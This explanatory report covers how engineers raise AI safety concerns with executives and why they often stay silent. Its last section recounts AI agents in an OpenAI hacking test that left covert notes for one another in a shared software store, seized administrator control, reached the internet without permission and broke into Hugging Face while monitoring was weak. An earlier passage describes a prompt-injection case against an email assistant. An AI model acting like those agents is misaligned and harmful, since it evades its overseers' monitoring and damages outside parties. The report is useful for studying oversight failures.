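# How engineers raise AI safety concerns with executives, and why technical risk is hard to put in business terms

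## How does a safety concern get from an engineer to the executives?

People who build AI systems are often the first in their company to learn that something is wrong with one, because they train the models, write the software around them and read the test results. The decision about what to do usually belongs to an executive, meaning the chief executive or another senior manager who controls money, staff and release dates. Managers, review meetings, committees and reporting lines stand between engineers and executives, and a concern can stall at any of them. Taking a concern to someone with more authority, because nobody at one's own level can settle it, is usually called escalation.

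Safety concerns here range from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to the severe harms that developers of the most capable ("frontier") models plan for, such as a model that helps criminals attack a power grid or one that its developer cannot shut down.

### Three kinds of concern

Sometimes an engineer's concern is that a system is not ready for release. Suppose a team has built an assistant that answers questions about medicines. It does well in English, but it gets doses wrong in a few per cent of Spanish conversations, and nobody has tested it on long conversations. No single part is broken, so the engineer is arguing about how much evidence is enough, and a reasonable colleague who wants to launch can disagree.

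An open security flaw is easier to demonstrate. Suppose an email assistant obeys instructions hidden in incoming messages, so anyone can email a customer and get the assistant to forward the whole mailbox. The engineer can show this on a laptop in two minutes. The argument is then about how soon an attacker will find the same trick and how much of the product to switch off in the meantime.

The hardest kind of concern to place is an architecture that a team built too fast. For example, a team might build a customer-service product from forty AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. To meet a deadline, the team gives all forty the same credential, a secret key that software uses to identify itself to a database. Nothing has gone wrong, but an attacker who steals the key from the weakest agent can reach everything that any of the forty can. The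 access logs cannot show which agent did what, and if the team cancels the key in an emergency, the whole product stops. Fixing this means rebuilding something that works, and no deadline forces anyone to start.

Companies have designed most of their routes for escalating concerns to handle releases and incidents. The shared key is neither a release nor an incident, so it is a good test of each route.

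### The routes upward

Engineers nearly always raise a concern with their line manager first. The manager can assign people to the fix, rearrange the team's schedule or escalate the concern, but usually cannot hold back a product that other departments are waiting for. The manager may also have promised the release date. Many concerns go no further than the manager, even though nobody rejects them. For example, the manager agrees that a shared key is bad practice and adds the fix to a list of later work, where it ranks below features that have deadlines.

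A launch or safety review comes next, before release. Reviewers from safety, security, legal and product teams read the test results and can approve the launch, attach conditions or send the product back. Some companies want an earlier review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A Chinese-language news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The file then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

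But reviewers can only weigh what is in the file. If the form has no question about languages, the Spanish doses may never come up. A meeting one week before a public launch is also a bad place to raise a problem that takes a month to fix.

Incident response is faster than ordinary escalation. Engineers take turns on call, and whoever is on duty receives alarms from monitoring software and messages from colleagues. That person can often act first and explain afterwards, by switching off a feature or cancelling an access key. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists employee escalation as one way the company may learn of a possible incident, alongside automated monitoring, user feedback and calls from the press.

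OpenAI went further in August 2026 and made stopping the default in some cases. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company designed its new monitors to alert safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas most of the other routes put it on the person raising the concern. But incident response only covers problems that are already happening, so an on-call engineer who gets a message about the shared key will rightly close it.

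A security or risk committee is better suited to that kind of problem. Its members are typically the heads of security, technology risk and legal affairs, and they can order a fix by a set date or record the risk and accept it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found a dedicated management risk committee at only one, the Emirati company G42. Other companies may have committees that they do not describe in public. When a model crosses one of Amazon's danger thresholds, the company's policy is instead to send a report to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president who runs the team that developed the model. Where a committee does exist, concerns probably go unresolved most often because the members rate them "medium", enter them in a register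 and look at them again next quarter.

Some frontier developers also have a safety advisory group, a standing panel that reviews the evidence on a model and tells leadership whether the safeguards are good enough. The panel can ask for more tests or propose conditions, but it only advises, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* lets leadership decide without it. Other staff produce the evidence, so an engineer has to know who they currently are, which can be unclear. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic model risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

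The board of directors can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee and may reverse a decision or order a different course. Most companies promise less. Nine of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues compared scored 10% or lower on having a board-level risk committee. Engineers seldom speak to directors anyway. Directors meet a few times a year and read what management sends them, which has been summarized twice by then.

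*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines much the same escalation path for outside evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. It notes that a senior employee in charge of safety may have reasons to play down awkward findings, or may lack the standing to get leadership to act on them. Going to the board helps only if the board is independent and can compel action, and someone has to define in advance which concerns are serious enough to take to it. All of this seems to apply at least as strongly to employees, who, unlike outside evaluators, have a manager and a promotion to think about.

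An anonymous reporting line lets engineers raise a concern without going through their managers, and some laws now require large developers to have one. Anthropic has committed to letting staff anonymously report breaches of its safety policy to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees that policy, or to the board if the report is about that officer. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update that adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. The person who receives a report can normally start an inquiry, but their authority to stop a launch depends on their position.

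Anonymous reporting lines tend to be narrow. Anthropic's is for breaches of the company's own policy, and forty agents sharing one key may not violate it. Anonymity also discourages detail, since a precise description of a flaw can reveal who wrote the report, and the investigator may have no way to ask follow-up questions.

### The four decisions, and risk acceptance

Once a concern reaches someone who can settle it, that person can ship the product, ship it with a safeguard, delay it or cancel it. For the medicines assistant, shipping means releasing it in every language as planned. A safeguard could be releasing it only in English or having it send every question about doses to a pharmacist. A delay would allow six weeks of testing in Spanish. Cancelling means giving up the product and writing off the work.

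In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyberattack capability in its own rules. OpenAI paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold and set out the stronger safeguards it would need for release. Anthropic, by contrast, held that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

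Few developers commit in advance to expensive steps such as halting development. Most of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues read contain no clear, binding promise to do so if safeguards prove insufficient. Companies revise these policies often, so any such count goes out of date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, had reached Version 3.4 by July 2026.

Deciding to go ahead without fixing a known risk is called risk acceptance, and it requires someone with the authority to answer for the outcome. This is normal, because every product ships with known faults and safeguards rarely remove a danger completely. The risk that remains is called residual risk. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, the chief executive or a delegate is the person who accepts it.

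OpenAI also describes how it is supposed to make that judgement. If the residual risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds measures that reduce the risk sufficiently. If the risk is within those levels, it may deploy, and it records why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The conditions are the valuable part of the record because a later engineer can check whether they have occurred. For the shared key, an executive might sign a note saying that the company will run on one key until June because the agents can read only test data, and that this acceptance ends if anyone connects them to real customer records. The meaning of "acceptable" is much vaguer. All twelve developers scored below 25% in the same comparison on defining how much risk they will tolerate.

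A manager who quietly closes a ticket has, in practice, also accepted the risk, but without the authority to do so and perhaps without noticing. The flaw remains either way, so an outsider can't distinguish this from an authorized acceptance until someone asks who made the decision.

### What each side knows

The engineer knows how the system can fail. In the case of the forty agents, the engineer knows which agent is easiest to break into, what the key gives access to, what the logs leave out, and that a proper repair would take two people three weeks. An executive who hears "we have a credential problem" knows none of this and cannot easily find out, because a second engineer would give an opinion in the same technical language.

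The executive knows the budget, the contracts and the competing demands. A late product may trigger a penalty clause. Four other teams may have asked for the same two people, each for a problem that its own engineers consider urgent. The pressures can also be larger. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock-market listings as they chose between pausing and continuing in August 2026. Engineers often hear little about any of this, partly because some of it is confidential.

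What an executive knows can sometimes strengthen the case for a fix. Suppose the sales department is about to sign a client who wants the agents to handle payroll. The engineer has rated the shared key a moderate risk because he believes the agents will only ever answer questions about deliveries. The payroll contract makes the risk severe, but neither the engineer nor the executive can see that alone.

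Researchers who study organisations use the term "voice" for telling people higher up about a problem and "silence" for withholding it. An engineer who mentions the shared key to a friend at lunch but never to a manager counts as silent. "Issue selling" is what employees do to get executives to attend to an issue, including how they frame it. The same engineer might present the key as a design fault, a likely cause of a breach or an obstacle to the payroll contract.

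Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that speaking up will not bring punishment or ridicule. It can vary within a company, so people in one team may readily admit mistakes while nobody in another does. Safety culture is broader, and means the shared habits and priorities that shape how an organisation treats danger when safety competes with other goals, such as meeting a launch date that the chief executive has already announced.

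## What do AI engineers do when they find a problem, and why do many say little?

Some engineers who find a problem take it to a manager. Others do the work badly on purpose, or say nothing and look for another job. Researchers know this mostly from engineers' own accounts. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed software engineers about ethical concerns they'd had with systems that an employer or client wanted them to work on, what they did about those concerns, and how it ended. The researchers received 115 responses in the summer of 2022 and then interviewed 21 of the respondents. They did not define "ethical", so the answers range from a faulty calculation to the existence of the arms industry.

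Widder and colleagues recruited through Twitter, programming message boards, chat channels about software ethics, the Stack Overflow blog and a developer meetup. People with a grievance were probably the most likely to reply, so the researchers make no claim about how common any concern is. Respondents also described their own conduct from memory, and such accounts tend to be flattering. They had been coding for 17 years on average, and 102 of the 115 lived in North America or Europe. At least 42 worked at firms with fewer than 100 people, which seldom have the committees and reporting lines of a frontier developer. Most of the interviewees were building some kind of "smart" system, but the survey closed a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time.

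Most of the worries were about what the software was for. Military uses troubled 17 respondents, privacy 14, advertising 13 and surveillance 11. Few described an unready or insecure system. Two mentioned building on vulnerable software frameworks, and one mentioned the safety of self-driving vehicles. The study therefore has little information on which AI safety concerns engineers have, but it describes in detail what happens to an engineer who has one.

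### From a bug to the reason the company exists

Widder and colleagues sort the concerns by how much of the employer's plans each one challenges. The narrowest are about bugs, where the software does something nobody wanted. A concern about a feature is wider, because a manager or client asked for the feature. Some engineers object to a whole product, and a few object to their company's purpose.

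One interviewee raised concerns about a bug on one project and a feature on another, with opposite results. The bug, in software that simulated construction cranes, looked like a safety problem. After a series of widely reported crane accidents, his colleagues were anxious to get the simulations right. They welcomed his report, investigated it at length and traced the bug to a data-entry error.

The feature was for an insurance client, who wanted the software to round down the GPS coordinates of properties before checking whether they qualified for cover. Rounding can move a property across the edge of a flood zone. Dropping everything after the second decimal place of a latitude, for example, can shift it by up to 1.1 kilometres. The engineer, who had lost belongings in a flood himself, saw that some owners would wrongly be refused insurance. He suggested that the software return "maybe"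 for properties on the boundary, so that someone could check them. The client cut him off and said she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, so he quit.

Since the same man made both reports, his skill at arguing probably doesn't explain the difference. The people around him already wanted correct crane simulations, and the accidents had made the danger vivid. The insurance client had asked for the rounding, and the homeowners who stood to lose their cover were not present. Two episodes can't show which of these factors mattered most.

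Engineers can offer fewer fixes when their concern is wider, such as an objection to a system's purpose or to the business itself. A consultant in the study had to build a model that would find customers likely to take on "unsustainable amounts of debt", so that a lender could profit from them. Changing the code would not resolve that objection, since a more accurate model does the harm more efficiently. Another interviewee worked on fraud prevention at a payday lender and came to object to payday lending, but he never thought he could raise this. He imagined the founders would reply "Alright, leave, I guess" if he told them to close the business or lose him.

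The same scale fits AI safety concerns fairly well. When the medicines assistant gives wrong doses in Spanish, that is a bug, and everyone at the company wants the doses to be right. The access key that forty agents share falls somewhere between a bug and a feature, since nobody wanted the weakness but somebody chose the shortcut. An engineer at a frontier developer who thinks the company should not train its next model at all is in much the same position as the man at the payday lender.

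Bugs are not always easy to get fixed either. One respondent thought companies outside the technology industry won't pay for maintenance while the software still runs, and a consultant said cost-cutting at his firm made it hard to do acceptable work.

### Fixing, bargaining, refusing and leaving

Proposing a technical fix is the least confrontational response. One interviewee worked on a workplace-compliance app, and his boss wanted it to show where employees were at all times, although most had installed it on their own phones. The engineer proposed geofencing, which would switch the tracking off when someone left the work site. His manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the idea as too much work.

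Some engineers tie the concern to something the employer already cares about. A machine-learning researcher worried that a tool for facial identification, which works out who is in a picture, would be used for surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too short-staffed to build it, and they switched to facial verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. One success among 21 interviews can't show whether such arguments work in general. Another interviewee wanted senior managers to stop or properly fund a job-matching service that did not vet employers well enough, and quoted the organisation's code of ethics to them.

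Refusal can be open or hidden. A programmer of hospital software believed a rushed update would endanger patients and told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he wasn't going to do it. Management backed off and reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Ultimatums had mixed results in the study, depending on how much leverage the person had and how broad the concern was. Another interviewee thought they work better when a group makes them. A few people asked for a different project, which is easier for senior staff at companies with many products.

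Some engineers resist covertly, which Widder and colleagues call quiet quitting. One respondent, whose employer wanted a way around spam filters, deliberately built one that worked poorly. Another only pretended to finish the task. Griffin, who studied the moral choices of AI developers, calls the same habit "malicious compliance" in Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, and includes falsely telling a manager that an unethical request is technically impossible.

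Quiet refusal may ease an engineer's conscience, but it is a bad way to deal with a safety problem because managers learn nothing from it and may believe the work is complete. A badly built spam tool mainly hurts the spammer, but a half-built safeguard on a medical assistant looks finished on the project plan, and patients then rely on it.

Most engineers who resigned had tried something else first. One respondent raised concerns with executives, started an ethics discussion group and left after seeing no progress. Leaving often changed nothing because the company hired a replacement. One man who had turned down a contract thought he might have done better to take it and do a bad job. But some projects depend on one person, and the engineer who had proposed geofencing heard after he resigned that the client had cancelled the project.

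Others acted through their choice of employer, turning down offers, dropping out of interviews or, in one case, considering a move to another state to get away from defence work. One man thought a project would break the law and asked for all its requirements documents, intending to take them to the FBI, but he never did. Hardly anyone mentioned unions, and the one interviewee who had tried to organise colleagues had done it alone.

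### Who can afford to object

Money had a large influence on whether people acted on their concerns. When Widder and colleagues asked what had made it harder to act, one person answered "Money", and another cited high prices and a family to support. People who had acted tended to mention savings, or parents who would take them in. One had just received a life insurance payment after his father's death and no longer needed the salary.

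Visa status can matter more than savings in an engineer's decision to speak up. One interviewee described Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas, which tie the right to stay to a job. Engineers who lose that job have a short time to find another or leave the country, so they take whatever work is available. This probably matters a lot in AI because the industry employs many engineers from abroad, but the study has no count of how many stayed silent for this reason.

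Job references matter too. A director told the interviewee who had quoted the code of ethics that their contract didn't allow them to be fired, but that the aid sector was small and their career in it was "pretty much over".

Hostile and hierarchical workplaces made people reluctant to speak up, while being able to approach executives directly made it easier. Friendliness could help or hinder. Some respondents found it harder to object because the boss was a nice man or because the owners had tried to bond with them. The machine-learning researcher found that working remotely helped, because he felt less attached to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion. So a warm team may still lack psychological safety, because people may keep quiet to avoid spoiling the mood.

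Raising a concern can also be miserable. The engineer from the insurance project called confronting the client one of the most terrifying moments of his life. He left more than one job over ethical concerns, and was once so upset about an assignment that he vomited in the car park before work. Afterwards he approached new jobs "trying to not get too involved", so that he could leave easily. He may therefore tell his next employer less than he told the crane company, even if the new employer has an excellent reporting line.

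Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers mainly lack the power to get problems fixed, which tools and courses that teach them to spot problems don't address. Their evidence is good but one-sided, because they did not interview the managers and clients on the other side of these disputes, some of whom may have had a decent reason for saying no. An engineer whose objection was mistaken would also be likely to remember the dispute as being about power.

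### Ethical awareness without ethical agency

Vlasceanu and Collins (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, which analysed interviews with AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. They used grounded theory, a method that builds categories from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis. Their central category is "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers could name problems such as inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that nobody can explain, according to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026). Many could also describe the safeguards they would add, but felt unable to put them in place.

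Vlasceanu and Collins give five reasons for this:

- Companies split the work into layers, so an engineer far from the users neither sees the harm nor feels responsible for it. Someone who maintains the database behind a medicines assistant never reads a conversation in Spanish.
- Checklists and software tools take the place of judgement.
- Leaders reward speed over rigour.
- Commercial pressure wears down people's motivation over the years.
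- Companies ask engineers for ethical judgements that nobody has trained them to make.

The researchers call the result "compliance theatre", meaning that an organisation displays its commitment to ethics without consistently acting on it. Suppose the team behind the medicines assistant fills in a bias checklist, publishes a standard description of the model and passes its launch review. The team has followed the procedure, but nobody has tested the doses in Spanish. Such paperwork can be worse than none if an executive takes it as evidence that someone has checked.

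Some managers who run these procedures seem to agree that they can be a formality. In *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, Gonzalez (2026) cites US research by the accounting firm EY in which 47% of AI decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed its own governance processes to deploy AI faster. Decision-makers have less reason than engineers to exaggerate the problem.

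Vlasceanu and Collins found support for their central category in every participant in the Manchester study, but they derived the category from those same interviews, so this isn't an independent test. The University of Manchester plans a larger survey to provide one. The researchers also argue that more ethics training won't fix the problem, which seems to conflict with the last of their five reasons, a lack of training. They may mean that training is useless without authority, which is a weaker and more plausible claim.

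Specialists may also lack the authority to require a fix. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work on AI ethics inside technology companies. Without backing from leadership, these workers had to rely on persuasion and diplomacy and bore the risk of pushing for change as individuals, which was particularly damaging for those from marginalised backgrounds. According to an account of the research by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, product teams often consulted them too close to launch, and they couldn't require a fix. They made progress with some teams and none with others. In *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), Ruster identifies four common barriers from the wider literature: a lack of "power to act", organisational culture, the belief that technology is neutral, and the habit of dividing systems into modules.

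### Why people keep quiet

The engineers in the 2022 survey had often raised concerns without success. By contrast, one of the Manchester engineers thought all of the concerns were valid but said, "I think none of them get raised."

A survey by Movchan Agency found a similar pattern. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82% of the AI workers who responded had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. Their reasons included fear of an industry blacklist (42%) and fear of losing the company shares that make up much of the pay at AI firms (40%). The survey is not academic research, so the percentages are rough at best.

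Academic researchers had found nearly the same proportion in other industries two decades earlier. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, advertising, pharmaceuticals and other fields. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they considered important. Only about half were generally comfortable speaking up. But most people with a long enough career will say they have kept quiet at least once, so neither survey shows how often employees stay silent or how serious the withheld problems were.

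People most often avoided discussing the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned, and 35% had kept quiet about problems with the organisation's processes or performance. Many of those who could speak only about some things said they could raise a problem with a specific task but not one with the organisation. This resembles the software study's distinction between a bug and a wider concern. An architecture that a team built too fast is awkward to raise because it is a flaw in how the organisation works and also reflects on whoever approved it.

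People most often told Milliken and colleagues that they kept quiet for fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, which would damage relationships they valued. The belief that speaking up would make no difference came third, according to NYU Stern's notice on Milliken and Morrison's research into employee silence (2015). When one man in information systems spoke up, his superiors told him to shut up and said he was becoming a troublemaker. He couldn't risk losing his job, so he turned himself into a "yes man". The insurance engineer drew much the same lesson from a similar experience.

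The sample was only 40 people, all from part-time MBA classes at one university. Such students presumably want promotion, and Milliken and colleagues cite earlier research in which ambitious employees filtered bad news the most. The 85% figure may therefore be too high for employees in general but about right for AI companies, where many people are ambitious and hold shares they could lose.

Employees can withhold or play down bad news even when they don't fear punishment. Psychologists call the general reluctance to pass on bad news the "mum effect". Doing so is unpleasant, even for a messenger who did nothing wrong. Milliken and colleagues review several studies in which subordinates also distorted what they told their superiors to play down the negative parts. People seem to do this most when they want promotion and don't trust their supervisor, though the evidence is inconsistent.

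This habit is easy to keep up in software projects because executives get much of their information from status reports, short summaries that often reduce each item to green, amber or red. Suppose an engineer tells the team lead that the assistant gets doses wrong in 4% of Spanish conversations. The lead writes that Spanish accuracy needs more work and marks it amber. The department head, who is reporting on twelve projects and knows that the team is working on the problem, writes "launch on track, minor language issues" and marks it green. None of the three has lied, but the lead left out the error rate and the department head removed any sign of danger, so the executive who reads the final report has no reason to ask about either.

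People also keep quiet because of what they assume about bosses. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) ran four studies of employees' assumptions about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate, beginning with interviews at a large corporation and a survey to test whether the findings held more widely. They identified five such beliefs (listed in a reader's summary, *Implicit voice theories*, 2012), which helped explain silence beyond what other factors explained. In the case of the shared key, an engineer might assume, roughly, that criticising the design means criticising the boss who approved it, that they need solid data or a solution before they say anything, that they mustn't go over their manager's head, that they mustn't embarrass their manager in front of others, and that people who complain don't get promoted.

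Any of these beliefs might be true of a particular manager, but employees take them for granted and seldom find out, so a manager who would have welcomed the news never gets it. The belief about solid data is especially harmful in safety work, because the most convincing data on a weak key is a break-in. The belief about going over a manager's head rules out escalation. Employees who stay silent for these reasons may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the researchers as saying that speaking up can seem risky simply "because it seems wrong or out of place".

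Managers have some influence over whether employees speak up. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a cross-industry survey in which Morrison, See and Pan found that employees' feeling that they have little power plays a key part in their silence. The effect was much weaker among employees who thought their supervisor was open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?*. Surveys can't fully separate cause from effect, since people who speak up may also come to see their supervisor as more open.

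All of this assumes that the engineer thinks the problem is worth raising and that others will believe it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), a theoretical paper, casts doubt on both. Its example is a developer who knows that a cache, a temporary store that makes software faster, keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. The developer sees this as a trade-off between speed and storage and doesn't consider privacy. If the developer does raise it, colleagues may trust an engineer on how the cache works but not on what it means for users, which they see as a matter for the legal or policy team. The paper argues that this is why encouraging people to speak up does little by itself. It reports no experiment, but the argument fits the flood case, where the client needed the engineer to write the software and had no interest in his opinion of it.

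### What speaking up has cost

Shane Jones of Microsoft found that Copilot Designer, the company's AI image generator, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Jones raised the problem inside the company, then went public in 2024 and took it to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to the Senate. *Case Studies*, a collection by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who want to report problems, lists Jones as still working at Microsoft. The company kept the product on the market but later updated some of its safety features. OpenAI also publicly acknowledged the problem, according to AIWI.

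Devin Kim says he was fired for raising safety concerns at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which he joined in 2024 and where he soon rose to a leadership position. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in a California state court for retaliation and wrongful discharge, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim alleges that he complained repeatedly that xAI was neglecting safety, above all with its chatbot Grok, and that this neglect "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from fomenting discrimination to helping spread weapons of mass destruction. He also alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's directions and fired Kim in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. xAI and SpaceX did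 not immediately respond to Reuters, which wrote the report. Kim now leads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

If Kim's account is right, the concern stalled one level below the person who might have acted on it, even though Kim had seniority and a presentation already arranged, two advantages most engineers lack. The court has yet to decide whether the account is right, and an employer can have several reasons for dismissing someone.

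The other people AIWI names faced different consequences. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000 in compensation, but remains unemployed. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which put at risk shares worth about $2 million, or 85% of his family's wealth. Three of the six have founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account. A colleague watching from inside a company could reasonably conclude that speaking up is survivable for people with savings and a public following.

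### Whose stories reach the public

AIWI found more than 70 whistleblowing cases and had published 22 of them by March 2026, six named and sixteen anonymous. It lists four of the six named cases as starting inside the company: Jones, Krupski, Timnit Gebru and Jack Poulson, the last two at Google. Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking for explanations of a censored search engine that Google was building for China, and then resigned. AIWI lists the other two, Frances Haugen of Facebook and Kokotajlo, only as external cases. AIWI says in its summary that internal channels came first in all six cases, but its case list supports this for only four.

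So most people who end up talking to regulators and reporters raised their concerns inside the company first. These cases can't show that raising concerns internally doesn't work, because a concern that a company fixes, like the crane bug, rarely becomes a whistleblowing case.

For example, suppose engineers at one company raise 1,000 concerns in a year. Managers settle 900 of them properly, and 5 of the 100 disappointed engineers go public. At a second company, managers properly settle only 100 of 1,000 concerns, and 45 of the 900 disappointed engineers go public. Internal reporting works nine times as often at the first company, but at both companies, every engineer who goes public first raised a concern internally that managers didn't settle properly.

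The number of cases, 5 against 45, is an imperfect clue because disappointed engineers' willingness to go public depends on their savings, their visas and how frightened they are. A company where nobody dares to raise a concern might produce no cases at all.

AIWI also reports that every named case had some effect on the company, but it counts greater public or regulatory scrutiny as an effect. A case that attracted no attention would also have been hard to find. AIWI worked from public information and did not ask the companies for their side.

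All sixteen anonymous cases became public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. In one of the xAI cases, the safety team had raised concerns internally about child sexual abuse material, and the company did not act on them. The rise in anonymous reports could mean that more is going wrong, that more reporters are asking, or that fewer people are willing to give their names. There is some support for the last explanation. According to one of the reports, OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to compare leaked news stories with what each employee had been able to see.

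## What happened to the warnings before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had noticed parts of the problem as early as late May, and two employees had complained to executives about weak monitoring months before the attack.

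Most accounts of ignored warnings come only from the employee who gave them. This case is better documented because OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that dates what its staff saw and did about it, though the report is still the company's own account. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the models' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, so the outside review covers the attack but none of the signals staff had noticed before it. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter to OpenAI objecting to this limit.

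### Six weeks of signals

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an AI agent using an improvised message board. Agents working on separate tasks had begun leaving notes for one another in a shared software store, which OpenAI had provided for downloading approved programs. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI's account of that week doesn't name the team or anyone the team told.

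On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity inside the research network. The responders traced it to a hacking test and worked out that the agents were using the store both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the test "was not required". OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but the responders probably thought the test explained the alarm, since a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. They also didn't find out until July that agents had taken administrator control of the store the day before the alarm.

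Late on 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it went down. Responders investigated the next day and found the takeover. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and, by the end of 6 July, had rebuilt the store with the known weaknesses blocked. They also told the software's maker about the flaw. These were sensible ways to deal with compromised software.

But the software was only part of the problem, because the models that had attacked it were still trying to solve the same tests. OpenAI says the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time. Its own responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May.

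OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Early the next day, agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an attacker had broken in. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. Another alarm went off inside OpenAI on 19 July, and by the next day its staff had evidence that their own models were probably the attackers.

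### The emails about monitoring

OpenAI's timeline covers technical events and the responses to them. It does not include an earlier warning, which The New York Times made public on 29 September in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the attack, two employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

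The reporters saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than someone's memory of a meeting. The two employees also say the company took no extra security measures in response, but we have only their word for that. In a Chinese-language account of the same investigation, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), they say staff raised worries about testing for months, and the company ignored them or acted too slowly each time. According to employees, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved.

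OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every security report or concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He also said OpenAI recognised it needed to move faster, had slowed some of its AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. In 凤凰网's account of the reply, he neither disputed the emails nor explained the executives' answer to them.

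The employees were right about the gap. OpenAI had for some time been monitoring its models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In its technical report, OpenAI says it had focused this monitoring on internal coding, and much less on research work such as these tests. An anonymous employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default. In a letter to OpenAI, Representative Casar's office listed reported cases in which monitoring had been disconnected during earlier tests, and said that no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied them.

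Other employees had received a similar answer about a different risk. Five people told Reuters that staff had warned for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily steal OpenAI's secrets (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Staff took these warnings to top leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. The five people are anonymous, and some may also have talked to *The New York Times*, so the two reports may not be independent.

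### What hindsight makes look clearer

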